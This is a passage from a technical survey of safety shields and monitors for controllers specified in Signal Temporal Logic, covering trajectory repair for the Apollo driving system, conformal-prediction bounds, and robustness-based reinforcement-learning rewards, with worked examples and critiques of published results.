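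Yüksel and colleagues prove that b never falls below −ε/γ when α(b) = γb. Since b counts time steps, the agent is at most ε/γ steps late, which is five steps when ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. But the solver chooses a new slack ε at every step, so the bound must use the largest value in the whole run, which isn't known in advance. The theorem doesn't limit ε, so it can't guarantee a maximum delay before the run starts. That is too weak for a battery that runs flat after exactly 90 steps.

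Yüksel and colleagues describe the learner as model-free, meaning that the learning algorithm doesn't use equations for the environment, but the shield around it needs a model. Besides the speed and disturbance bounds, the shield needs the current position and velocity of every target. It also assumes that the agent can immediately move in any direction at any speed up to its maximum. For a car, the shield would also have to calculate how long it takes to turn, which Yüksel and colleagues leave out of scope.

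Each episode also starts from a state in which some order of tasks is feasible. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but with a real robot, someone has to make sure it is in such a state before learning resumes. After each step, the learning algorithm stores the corrected command with the reward, so the policy learns from what the agent actually did.

### Repairing a planned trajectory

Self-driving software usually plans several seconds ahead, so a shield can check the plan before the car carries it out. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) is such a shield for Apollo, an open-source driving system. It takes its rules from the formalised Chinese traffic laws described earlier. It sits between Apollo's planner and the module that produces steering and braking commands, and treats both as black boxes.

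The repair follows these steps:

1. Combine the planned trajectory with Apollo's predictions of traffic and traffic lights, and compute the robustness of the law.
2. If the result is at most a threshold θ, find the earliest time at which the plan up to that point scores below θ.
3. Compute how strongly the robustness depends on each variable at that time. These slopes form the gradient.
4. Choose the variable with the steepest slope among those the car can control, such as its speed or position.
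5. Change this variable by (θ − robustness)/slope. If the change lowers the robustness, halve it until the robustness rises.
6. Send the edited trajectory on, then check simple commands such as the lights.

In the example from *REDriver*, the traffic light turns red at t = 8 s and θ is 10. The planned distances to the stop line at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds are 44, 30.66, 19.17, 8.15 and −0.75 m, so the car would cross the line on red. The law applies within 2 m of the line, which gives robustness values of 42, 28.66, 17.17 and 6.15 for the plan up to each of the first four points. The value at 6 s is the first below θ. The slope is 0.5 for both the distance to the stop line and the distance to the junction, so the program moves the car back by (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7 m.

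That is twice as far as necessary, because the program treats the distances to the stop line and the junction as independent. Both are at the same place, so moving the car changes the two distances together. A shift of 3.85 m would have raised the robustness to 10, while 7.7 m raises it to 13.85.

The bigger problem is that the repair leaves the other points unchanged, so the plan still puts the car 0.75 m past the line at 8 s. To follow it, the car would have to average 1.7 m/s between 4 and 6 s and then 8.3 m/s between 6 and 8 s, so it would slow down and then accelerate through the red light. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore such links between variables, because including them would amount to rebuilding the planner. Apollo keeps producing new plans and the program checks each one, so later repairs can complete the correction. But the proof shows only that a small enough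 change raises a smoothed version of the robustness, not that the repaired plan obeys the law or that the car can follow it.

### What the repair achieved

Sun and colleagues chose three junction scenarios in which Apollo often breaks the traffic-light law and ran each one 100 times per setting in a simulator. The table gives the share of runs that obeyed the law.

| Scenario | Apollo alone | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 1.0 |
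|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40% | 73% | 93% | 99% | 80% |
| Single-direction junction | 18% | 26% | 88% | 96% | 35% |
| T-junction | 45% | 41% | 53% | 42% | 43% |

The first two improvements are large. At the T-junction, the best result at any threshold was 55%, and with 100 runs a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance. Traffic there was heavy, and Apollo's emergency stop command overrides the repaired plan.

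With the threshold θ set to 0, the program often acts too late. At θ = 1.0 performance collapses, because many lawful trajectories have a robustness of exactly 1 and the program starts to "repair" them. At the single-direction junction, the share of plans it changed rose from 4% to 43%. A designer who changed the units of a predicate would unknowingly change the value of θ at which this happens. Sun and colleagues report each improvement at its best threshold, so someone who has to fix θ in advance should expect slightly smaller improvements.

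At the first two junctions, Apollo mostly failed because it hesitated at a green light, and the repair made it drive on. This satisfies the formalised law, which requires a car to move on green, but is different from preventing a dangerous manoeuvre. So the results don't show how the program would perform if most violations came from driving too fast or too close.

Checking a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and at most 12, adding about 4 to 6% to Apollo's planning time. Repairs moved the trajectory by less than a metre on average. All of this assumes accurate sensor data.

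### The effect of smoothing on the repair

The minimum and maximum in ordinary robustness pass the whole gradient to a single sample. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) treats this as an obstacle to optimisation and spreads the gradient over several samples. Sun and colleagues use the log-sum-exp approximation with a constant of 10. Apollo's plans contain hundreds of points, and with 300 of them the smooth minimum can be up to ln(300)/10 = 0.57 too low, which is a large error when the useful thresholds lie between about 0.2 and 0.9. The program uses the exact robustness to decide whether to act, so smoothing can't make it miss a violation at that stage.

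A shield that relies on the smoothed value alone could allow a violation of the formula. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) tested log-sum-exp smoothing in simulation with a wheeled robot and a robot arm working next to a person. In both cases, the smoothed robustness was positive for a trajectory that violated the formula. When it was used as a constraint in planning the wheeled robot's path, the solver returned a path that violated the formula.

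Subtracting the largest possible error ensures that a positive value means the formula is satisfied, but it weakens the gradient. As the arm's task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the gradient that fell on the violating samples dropped from 0.22 to 0.04, so a solver would mostly adjust samples that were already fine. Damera and colleagues propose a different approximation based on the sparsemax function, which gives no weight to samples far from the extreme value. It never exceeds the exact robustness, and in the same test all of the gradient stayed on the violating samples. They claim an immediate advantage only for solvers that use only the gradient, which include repairs like REDriver's.

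### Repairs that the car can follow

*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) includes a model of the vehicle's motion. The method keeps the original plan as long as possible and replaces the rest. To do this, it first computes the time at which a rule violation becomes certain, and then the latest time before that at which a compliant trajectory still exists.

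In the car-following plan with the late recovery (12, 10, 7, 4, 6, 9, 13), the violation becomes certain at t = 5, when the deadline passes. If the gap can grow by up to 5 m per second, the car can still follow the plan until t = 4, because 6 m can become 11 m in the last second. If the gap can grow by only 3 m per second, a new plan has to start at t = 3. REDriver doesn't do this calculation because it has no model of what the car can do.

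A logic solver then selects the predicates that the new part of the plan should satisfy. A second calculation finds the states the car can reach while obeying the rule, and an optimiser selects a trajectory through them. Lin and colleagues tested the method in simulators and on a real vehicle, where it made the car stop before a stop line for the required time. If the calculation shows that no compliant trajectory exists from any point of the plan, another component has to take over.

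Work after REDriver moved away from gradients. In *μDrive* (2024), users write rules that adjust the settings of Apollo's planner. In test scenarios for several traffic laws, the car complied in 90 to 100% of runs, whereas Apollo alone stayed below 50%. *FixDrive* (2025) writes these rules automatically. It finds the moments of the near miss and the violation in a recorded run and gives pictures of both to a language model, which drafts the rule. Because the planner still computes the trajectory, this approach avoids the mismatched waypoints of a direct repair. But FixDrive can write a rule only after a similar violation has occurred, and there is no proof that the rule will prevent the next one.

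### Choosing a design

| Design | Motion model | Computation per step | Formulas | When no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| optimisation at every step | exact; linear in practice | mixed-integer program, 10–49 ms in tests | any with a bounded horizon and convex predicates | the problem has no solution, and the algorithm has no fallback |
| time-varying barrier | exact; unlimited commands in every direction | small quadratic program, 5 ms on average | no "or" and no nesting | the assumptions rule this out |
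| sequential barrier | agent with a known top speed that can turn at once; bounded disturbance | small quadratic program, plus a search for the order of tasks | timed and repeated visits, including alternatives | the agent arrives late |
| gradient repair | none for the car | under 2.5 ms on average | all operators, linear predicates | it edits the plan anyway and may leave the violation in place |
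| late branching | vehicle model with limits | logic solver, reachable sets and an optimiser | all operators | it finds no point at which to branch off |

For car following, both forms of repair and the optimisation-based shield can use φ as written, while the barrier methods need a reformulation. All of them also need an assumption about how the car ahead will move. Most take its future motion as given, so their guarantees no longer hold if the other driver brakes unexpectedly. The sequential barrier assumes only a top speed for the object it tracks and plans for the worst case. On a motorway, the same caution would require the shield to keep the gap from ever falling below 5 m, because no follower can guarantee recovery from a 4 m gap if the car ahead brakes hard.

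## Shielding on predictions with measured error

An engineer rarely has an equation for what the driver ahead will do, but may have recordings of many past drives. A program can learn from some of them to predict the next few seconds, and its errors on the others show how accurate it is. Conformal prediction turns those errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. A monitor or shield can then evaluate the formula on the worst trajectory within that bound.

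### Split conformal prediction

The method splits the recorded runs into two groups. One group trains the predictor, and the other, the calibration set, measures its errors. If the same runs were used for both, the errors would look too small, because the predictor would be tested on the data it was trained on.

Suppose the running example has reached t = 4, with gaps of 12, 10, 7, 4 and 6 m, and the predictor expects 11.5 m at t = 5 and 13.5 m at t = 6. With those values, φ would have a robustness of 1.5. To find out how optimistic such a number can be, the engineer cuts nine calibration runs off at t = 4, predicts the rest of each, and subtracts the actual robustness from the predicted one. In order of size, the errors are

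−0.6, −0.3, −0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.9

With k calibration runs and a permitted miss rate δ, the bound C is the p-th smallest error, where p is (k + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.

| Permitted miss rate δ | p | C | Lower bound on robustness, 1.5 − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| 5% | 10 | infinite | none |

With an allowed failure probability of 20%, the lower bound is positive, so the monitor can certify a second before the gap recovers that φ will hold, but at 10% it can't. At 5%, the rule requires the tenth-smallest error and only nine were measured, so the engineer needs at least 19 runs.

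If the new run comes from the same source as the nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% probability of being among the eight smallest. This holds for errors of any size or distribution, though a poor predictor produces a larger C. The ten runs must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable.

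### Monitoring with predicted values

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) calls this calculation the direct method. The predictor forecasts the signals, not the robustness, so changing the formula requires new error calculations but no retraining. But a single lower bound doesn't show which part of the formula is at risk.

Their indirect method bounds the signal at each future moment and computes the worst robustness within those bounds. For all H bounds to hold together with probability 1 − δ, each may fail with probability only δ/H. In the car-following case, two moments remain, so a total failure probability of 20% allows 10% for each. With nine calibration runs, the error bound at each moment is the largest error observed at that moment. If these errors are 2.1 m at t = 5 and 3 m at t = 6, the lower bounds on the gap are 9.4 m and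 10.5 m. The worst robustness is −0.6, which the engineer can trace to the recovery at t = 5.

Because δ is divided among the steps, longer horizons require more calibration runs. In one test, Lindemann and colleagues monitored whether a simulated F-16 would stay above 750 m for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. With δ = 5%, each step is allowed a miss rate of 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with the 5,680 runs they had, the rule selects the largest error across all runs at each step.

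On 100 test flights, the direct bound held in 96. The direct method was also tested on two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, with only 200 calibration runs for each, too few for the indirect method. One formula followed the recover-and-settle pattern and required that whenever the car is 1.25 or more from the lane centre, it return to less than 1.25 within five seconds and then stay there for five seconds. The bound held in 98 of 100 runs for one controller and 92 of 100 for the other, which is compatible with a target of 95%.

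Lindemann and colleagues also count the runs in which the statement "if the monitor certifies the formula, then it holds" was true, and get 98 to 100 out of 100 in every case. The statement is automatically true for a run without a certificate, so the figure means little without the number of certified runs.

### What the probability refers to

The 80% in the car-following example applies to the whole procedure, including calibration. If we repeated it many times, each time collecting nine new calibration runs, computing C and driving one more run, the actual robustness would be no lower than the prediction minus C in at least 80% of the repetitions. Lindemann and colleagues call this marginal coverage.

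In practice, an engineer collects one calibration set and reuses it. For independent runs, the true coverage from a set of nine varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. For the 5,680 flights, the standard deviation is about 0.3 points, so a large fixed set is good enough.

The probability does not apply to the drive in progress either. If one drive in ten is on a wet road, a bound that holds in 80% of all drives can still fail on every wet one.

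The proof limits how often the monitor certifies a run that then fails, as a share of all runs rather than of certified runs. With δ = 5%, the bound may fail in about 50 of 1,000 runs. If the monitor certifies only 100 of these runs, all 50 failures could be among them, and half the certificates could be wrong. The theorem is easy to misread as a guarantee about certified runs, because it gives the formula a probability of at least 1 − δ "if" the predicted robustness exceeds C. Lindemann and colleagues note that their probabilities are unconditional.

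The bound also holds only for one prediction time chosen in advance, such as step 230 of the flight. A monitor that predicts again at every sample can be wrong each time. If each prediction has a miss rate of 5%, the rates for 20 predictions add up to 100%, so the sum no longer rules out a miss in every run.

### Changed conditions

Calibration runs often come from a simulator, but the robot will work in a real building. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to such cases, provided that the difference between the two conditions has a known bound. One measure of this difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest change in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If this distance is at most ε, the engineer can run the ordinary procedure with δ − ε in place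 of δ.

In the example, δ = 20% and ε = 10% give the same result as a miss rate of 10%. C rises from 1.1 to 1.9, and the monitor can no longer certify φ. If ε is as large as δ, no amount of data yields a finite bound. Dividing δ among future moments makes the limit on ε much lower. In the altitude test, the indirect method could tolerate only an ε below 0.025%.

Zhao and colleagues therefore give each run a single score. They divide the error at each future moment by the largest error at that moment in a separate set of runs, and take the largest ratio as the score. One bound on this score covers every moment, so the miss rate stays at δ however long the horizon is. A variant does the same for the margin of each predicate.

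In a test with simulated aircraft altitudes, the standard deviation of the noise was raised from 3 to 3.5 ft, and ε was estimated at 0.142. The direct method reached the 80% target only with the correction, while the indirect methods reached it without the correction because they are more cautious.

A second test used a simulated robot arm that had to carry a box past a human inspector, moving it slowly near that person, and put it down at a target. In the new conditions, the box's starting area was shifted by 1 cm in each of two directions. The indirect methods again exceeded 80%. The study excluded runs in which the arm failed to place the box, so it doesn't show how the monitor would behave in them.

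The weak point is ε, which Zhao and colleagues estimated from 800 runs under each set of conditions. An engineer with 800 runs under the new conditions could simply calibrate on them. The estimate also isn't guaranteed to be an upper limit. For the robot arm, the starting areas are squares with sides of 20 cm, and geometry gives a total variation distance of 0.0975 between the starting positions, whereas the direct test used an estimated ε of 0.051. Zhao and colleagues say that in practice ε can serve as a tuning parameter, but then the stated probability is only as reliable as the guess. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the same correction to formulas that also describe relations in space.

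### How a shield changes its own test conditions

A monitor doesn't interfere, so the next drive can resemble the calibration drives, but a shield deliberately changes the drive by overriding commands. Suppose that at t = 4 the nominal controller's command gives a predicted gap of 10.5 m at t = 5. The predicted robustness is 0.5, and subtracting 1.1 for prediction error gives a lower bound of −0.6. The shield then tests harder braking, which gives a predicted gap of 11.5 m and a lower bound of 0.4, so it applies that command.

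But the 1.1 comes from drives in which the nominal controller chose the braking. Those drives may include few cases of hard braking at a gap of 6 m, and the predictor may be worse at them. The 80% relied only on the new run being exchangeable with the calibration runs, and it no longer is once the shield chooses the braking. A shield that picks the command with the highest of many predictions also tends to pick one whose prediction is too high.

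Other road users can react to the change as well. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of a pedestrian whose decision to cross depends on whether the car accelerates. Data on pedestrians in front of a slow car don't give a valid bound for a faster one. They break the circle in rounds:

1. Start with a plan cautious enough to be safe, using a large error bound.
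2. Drive this plan several times and record how far the pedestrians stray from the prediction.
3. Compute a new conformal bound from these runs.
4. Add a margin for the next change of plan, equal to the largest change in any command times a constant β.
5. Compute the new plan with the enlarged bound, and repeat.

If the measured bound is 1.1 m, β is 2 m per m/s², and no command changes by more than 0.3 m/s², the next plan has to allow for an error of 1.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.7 m. The method needs some knowledge of how other road users move, because β limits how strongly they can respond. Commands stay fixed within each round, so the method suits a planner better than a shield that reacts at every sample.

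Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues correct each bound for the calibration set they have. To be 95% sure that the set gives at least 80% coverage, they subtract √(ln 20/(2N)) from the allowed miss rate of 20%, where N is the number of runs. This leaves about 16% with 1,000 runs. With fewer than 38 runs, the subtracted term is more than 20%, so no allowed miss rate remains.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) adjusts the error bound during operation instead. It protects a safety margin at the next step and doesn't use an STL formula. Its guarantee assumes that the adjustment keeps the actual miss rate close to the chosen one, which may not hold if behaviour changes suddenly.

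### The F-16 airspeed study

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, put a conformal bound inside a shield for a learned controller. The controller sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 ten times a second for 60 seconds and has to hold a commanded airspeed, normally 500 ft/s. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The simulation changes only the airspeed V and the engine power, and the aircraft otherwise stays in straight, level flight. With sp for the commanded speed and T for the end of the run, the formula is

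G[T−W,T](|V − sp|/sp ≤ τ)

In the normal case τ is 5% and W is 10 seconds, so the airspeed must stay between 475 and 525 ft/s for the last 10 seconds.

To calibrate the shield, Beirami and Islam recorded the trained controller under normal conditions, fitted a linear formula that predicts the next airspeed from the current speed, power and throttle, and took the error bound for δ = 30%. At every step, the shield then does the following:

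1. It considers throttle settings within a fixed distance of the previous one.
2. For each setting, it predicts the next airspeed with its error interval and repeats the prediction for six steps, or 0.6 seconds.
3. It computes the worst robustness within the intervals.
4. If some setting gives a positive result, it applies "the most permissive" such setting, and otherwise the one with the highest result.

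Beirami and Islam don't define "most permissive", which presumably means closest to the controller's command. A shield that followed their printed equation would always pick the setting with the highest worst-case robustness, ignoring the learned controller altogether, so it's worth checking the published code before repeating the study.

They compared three versions at four levels of stress, with 20 runs for each combination. The last three columns show the satisfaction rate.

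| Level | Band and final window | Disturbances | No shield | Rule-based filter | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5%, 10 s | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 4%, 8 s | small limit on throttle rate, slight noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 3%, 6 s | throttle limit, more delay or noise | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | 2%, 5 s | different aerodynamics, throttle limit, stronger noise and delay, change of commanded speed mid-run | 60% | 75% | 95% |

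The shield slows the aircraft's response. When the commanded speed dropped from 500 to 450 ft/s under normal conditions, the airspeed settled in 2.3 seconds without a shield, 4.7 with the filter and 6.3 with the conformal shield. Beirami and Islam describe this performance as near the baseline. The formula checks only the end of the run, so the delay doesn't affect the result, but four extra seconds would violate the two-second deadline in φ.

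### Testing the study's claims

Beirami and Islam conclude that the shield gives a strong probabilistic guarantee when conditions change. The satisfaction rates are encouraging, but they have no such guarantee.

The bound allows too many misses. The error of each one-step prediction can exceed its bound up to 30% of the time, and the shield chains six predictions without a joint bound. The six miss rates add up to 180%, so summing them gives no guarantee. If misses were independent and occurred 30% of the time, all six predictions would be within bounds only 12% of the time. The later predictions also start from predicted speeds, so their errors can accumulate in ways that one-step errors don't capture. Using the largest error over six steps as a single score, as Zhao and colleagues do for longer horizons, would fix this part of the problem.

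The calibration also pools errors from individual time steps, whereas Lindemann and colleagues use one error per run. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, and most of a 60-second run is steady flight, which is easy to predict. If an aircraft takes 2.3 seconds to settle, the transition makes up about 4% of the steps. Every prediction during the transition could miss with the overall miss rate still far below 30%.

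Beirami and Islam also calibrated on undisturbed flights but tested with different aerodynamics, noise and delay. Their algorithm allows for a correction like that of Zhao and colleagues, but they report no value for ε. The shield also changes the throttle settings from those that produced the calibration data.

The comparison is weak evidence about STL shields in general, because the rule-based "STL shield" never evaluates the formula and only limits how fast the throttle can change. The conformal shield has the same kind of limit, so the difference between 75% and 95% is an estimate of what prediction adds to that limit.

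That estimate is uncertain. In the hardest case, the formula held in 19 of 20 runs with the conformal shield, 15 with the filter and 12 with neither. The 95% confidence intervals are about 75–100% for the conformal shield and 51–91% for the filter. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.18 for the difference between them, so it could easily be chance. The p-value for the conformal shield against neither is 0.02, which is reasonable evidence that the shield helped in this simulation. Each level both tightens the formula and adds disturbances, so the results don't show which caused the failures.

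Beirami and Islam report a mean robustness of 0.017 for the filter, which seems too high if 75% of the runs satisfy the formula. With a 2% band, the robustness of a run is at most 0.02, reached only if the airspeed is exact throughout the window. If 15 of 20 runs satisfy the formula and the other five have negative robustness, the mean is at most 0.015. Either the reported mean or the 75% is wrong, or they calculated the mean differently from the definition they give.

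### Looking ahead to the end of the formula

A lookahead of 0.6 seconds is also short for a formula about the end of a 60-second run. In the normal case, no predicted sample falls inside the final window until t = 49.4 s, and Beirami and Islam don't explain how the shield scores the airspeed before then. A task with a distant deadline, such as reaching a charger within 60 steps, needs a longer lookahead.

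Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, supervise large pretrained models that follow instructions such as "find a pen" and assign a probability to each of a limited number of actions. For each action, their program simulates the action and then a backup policy designed to satisfy the formula, continuing to the end of the formula's horizon. If the resulting trajectory has positive robustness, the action stays available. Otherwise, the program sets its probability to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities, which keeps their relative sizes the same.

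This shield can enforce deadlines and sequences of tasks, but its guarantee assumes exact, deterministic equations of motion and a known map of walls and large obstacles. It therefore uses no measured prediction error, so its tests can't show whether a conformal shield works. If a learned predictor replaced the equations, the shield would need an error bound for the entire remaining trajectory, measured on runs in which the shield was limiting the available actions.

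## Using robustness as a training reward

An engineer who has a formula and a program that computes its robustness can use that robustness as a training reward instead of designing one by hand. A recovery that falls 1 m short scores better than one that falls 6 m short, so the learner is rewarded for improving even before it satisfies the formula. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, say that such rewards avoid the loopholes of hand-made ones. They avoid some loopholes but introduce others. For example, the robustness of φ keeps rising as the car drops further behind the traffic it should be following.

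### One score for a whole drive

Standard reinforcement learning gives the agent a reward after every action, but robustness is defined over a whole trajectory. In the running example, the robustness of φ cannot be computed before t = 5. The agent could receive the robustness value of 1 as a reward at the end, but it would then need many episodes to learn which of its commands led to that reward.

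The agent also needs a memory. Suppose the gap is 6 m at t = 4. If the earlier gaps were 12, 10, 7 and 4 m, the car has to widen the gap to 10 m by the next sample. If they were 12, 10, 8 and 7 m, φ requires nothing more of the car. A policy based only on the current gap can't distinguish the two cases. Robustness therefore breaks the Markov property, which standard methods assume: that the current state and action are enough to determine the reward and the probability of each next state.

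The "if … then" part of φ has a horizon of 2 s, so at one sample per second the agent must store three samples. If the program rounds the gap to one of 50 values, there are 50³ = 125,000 possible histories instead of 50 states. At ten samples per second, the agent must store 21 samples, and there are about 5 × 10³⁵ possible histories.

### Q-learning on stored histories

The first solution accepted this growth. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it makes the update

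Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over all next actions a′. They replaced each state with the last τ samples, which restores the Markov property.

The log-sum-exp formula from the section on computing robustness can be used to give the agent a reward at every step. For a formula that starts with G, each reward is −e^(−βρ), where ρ is the score of the inner formula on the last τ samples. The sum of these rewards rises and falls with the smooth minimum. In the running example with β = 1, the values 7, 5, 2, 1 and 3 give rewards of about −0.001, −0.007, −0.135, −0.368 and −0.050, and the agent receives each one two seconds after the moment it refers to. If the recovery came too late, so that the fourth value was −1, the fourth reward would be about −2.718, larger in magnitude than the other four combined.

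Wang and colleagues later used the same construction to train agents to tolerate delays, which requires even more memory. To tolerate a delay of one sample in the running example, the agent must store four gaps instead of three, so the table grows from 125,000 histories to 6.25 million.

### Flags instead of histories

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaces the stored history with one number, called a flag, for each inner temporal operator. For example, a robot might have to visit regions A and B at least every 3 minutes, with one sample a minute. After a visit to A, the flag for A is 1, and it then falls to 2/3, 1/3 and 0 at successive samples. The visit counts while the flag is positive. Each flag has four possible values, so a map with 36 cells needs 36 × 4 × 4 = 576 states, compared with 36⁴, or about 1.7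 million, for stored histories.

The printed update rule swaps the minimum and the maximum. It also tests the robot's new cell, whereas the definition just above it uses the old cell. A visit counts for the full three minutes only if the rule tests the old cell.

Flags record whether a condition holds but not by how much, so the reward loses the graded score that made robustness attractive. The method also covers only part of STL. It can't handle φ directly, because the "if" part of φ applies to the start of the two-second window, while the flags apply to the end. An engineer can write a special counter for φ. At one sample per second, the counter needs only four values, as shown in the section on shields from the formula alone.

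Venkataraman and colleagues state that the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula is at most ln(T − τ + 2)/β below the best possible, where T is the formula's horizon. This bound can't hold in general when outcomes are random. With scores of only 0 and 1, each moment that satisfies the inner formula earns −e^(−β) and each violation earns −1. The total therefore depends only on the number of violations, and β doesn't affect which policy has the highest expected reward.

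Suppose an agent can drive in two ways. The first breaks the rule at all five moments in half of the runs and never in the other half, an average of 2.5 violations per run. The second breaks it once in every run. The agent prefers the second because it averages fewer violations, even though it never satisfies φ and the first satisfies it half the time. With β = 10, the theorem guarantees that φ is satisfied at least 34% of the time.

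Tabular methods are now mostly of historical interest. The 2026 experiments described below use PPO, the algorithm from the F-16 study, to train neural networks. The networks can take continuous gaps and speeds as input, but they can use past inputs only if they have a memory.

### Paying for the latest window

A simpler idea is to compute robustness on the part of the trace seen so far and give it as the reward at every step. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) lists Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's 2019 work on reward shaping among the studies that use robustness as a reward. If the program rewards the agent at each step with the inner value of φ for the latest three samples, which span two seconds, the agent maximises the sum of these values, which can rank drives differently from their minimum.

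| Gap from t = 0 to t = 6 (m) | φ | Robustness | Sum of the five inner values | Sum of −e^(−value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, 7, 4, 6, 11, 13 | true | 1 | 18 | −0.56 |
| 12, 10, 7, 4, 6, 9, 13 | false | −1 | 16 | −2.91 |
| 6 throughout | true | 1 | 5 | −1.84 |
| 12 throughout | true | 7 | 35 | −0.005 |
| 45 throughout | true | 40 | 200 | almost 0 |

With the plain sum, the drive that violates φ earns 16 points and the steady drive at 6 m, which satisfies φ, earns 5. The exponential reward ranks these two drives correctly, but it can fail on longer drives. With β = 1, eight moments with a margin of 1 m reduce the total reward more than one recovery that falls 1 m short. With β = 5, it would take about 22,000 such moments.

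Discounting adds another distortion. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a violation one minute ahead has 0.2% of the weight of an immediate one, whereas the minimum in robustness weights both equally.

If the reward is the running robustness of the whole formula, it stays negative after the first violation of an "always" rule and no longer distinguishes good driving from bad. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) therefore recommends formulas with short horizons for training and keeps those with long horizons for judging complete episodes.

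### Funnels

Saxena and colleagues get timing into the reward without any memory of past states. Their funnel is a tolerance that shrinks as the deadline approaches:

γ(t) = (γ₀ − γ∞)e^(−lt) + γ∞.

The reward is ρ(s) + γ(t) − ρ_max, where ρ(s) is the current margin and ρ_max is the largest possible margin. This γ(t) is unrelated to the discount factor. The designer chooses l so that the margin must be at least zero at the deadline.

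Suppose a car must keep its gap d within 3 m of 15 m from t = 4 onwards, and d can range from 0 to 50 m. The reward is then γ(t) − |d − 15|, where γ(t) is the tolerance at time t. With γ∞ = 1, the tolerance starts at 35 m, falls to 9.2 m at t = 2 and 3 m at t = 4, and later approaches 1 m. The reward is positive as long as the gap stays inside this funnel.

In the experiments, agents trained on a simulated pendulum, a wheeled robot, a robot arm and several standard control tasks, and one policy also ran on a real wheeled robot. In one comparison, the robot had to stay within 1 unit of a point for 200 steps. The funnel policy reached a robustness of 0.938 and the flag method reached 0.102, each after just under four hours of training. Both values are positive, so both policies satisfied the formula. The flag method's reward doesn't measure the margin of satisfaction, so it gives no incentive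 to increase it.

In another test, the robot had to be in one circle from step 900 to 1,300 and in a second circle from step 1,600 to 2,000. It learned the task with the funnel but not without it. This is odd, because when only one requirement is active, the funnel adds an amount to the reward that depends only on the time, not on what the robot does. If all episodes have the same length, every policy receives the same extra total, so the funnel doesn't change which policy is best. The difference must come from how the training proceeded or from chance, and the evidence is a single plotted path for each version. The funnel can change which policy is best only when time windows overlap, because the program then takes the minimum of several funnel rewards.

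The method has no formal guarantee, and its grammar doesn't allow a recovery deadline inside an outer "always", so φ would need rewriting. The formula in the pendulum example probably contains a misprint and is worth checking before reuse. It subtracts the smaller of the angle error and the speed error, so a pendulum that hangs motionless at the wrong angle would get the highest possible reward, yet the published curves show the pendulum at the right angles.

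### The formula as a constraint

All of these methods make the formula the goal. A designer who wants a fast trip that also satisfies φ can instead maximise an ordinary reward and treat the formula as a constraint, as in Ikemoto and Ushio's *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022). In general, Lagrangian relaxation turns the constraint into a penalty whose weight, the multiplier, rises during training while the policy violates the constraint too much and falls when the policy satisfies it with a margin.

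In the tailgating example from the first section, tailgating caused a violation in one episode out of a hundred, and the 100-point penalty was too small to discourage it. Any penalty above 200 points would have been enough, but a designer rarely knows both how much reward tailgating adds and how often it causes a violation. If the designer permits fewer violations than one in a hundred episodes, the multiplier rises until the expected penalty outweighs the reward from tailgating.

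The constraint applies to the average over many runs, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular run will meet it. Training adjusts the multiplier in response to violations, so the agent has to commit some during training. The memory problem also remains, since Bozkurt and colleagues and Saxena and colleagues both list this method among those that store past states.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small automaton that runs alongside the environment, tracks progress through the task and outputs the reward. The agent observes the machine's state as well as its own, so it can base its actions on which requirements are still unmet.

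Gómez Ruiz and colleagues design the machine by hand and use STL formulas to trigger its transitions. In one test, an agent in a grid world had to pick up a key and then open a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, the average reward over five training runs was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it. The 0.20 average and its spread match what one success in five runs would produce. On a 7 × 7 grid, the two versions performed equally well. The formula for picking up the key only requires the agent to hold it at some point, so the gain probably comes from rewarding an intermediate step, not from anything specific to STL.

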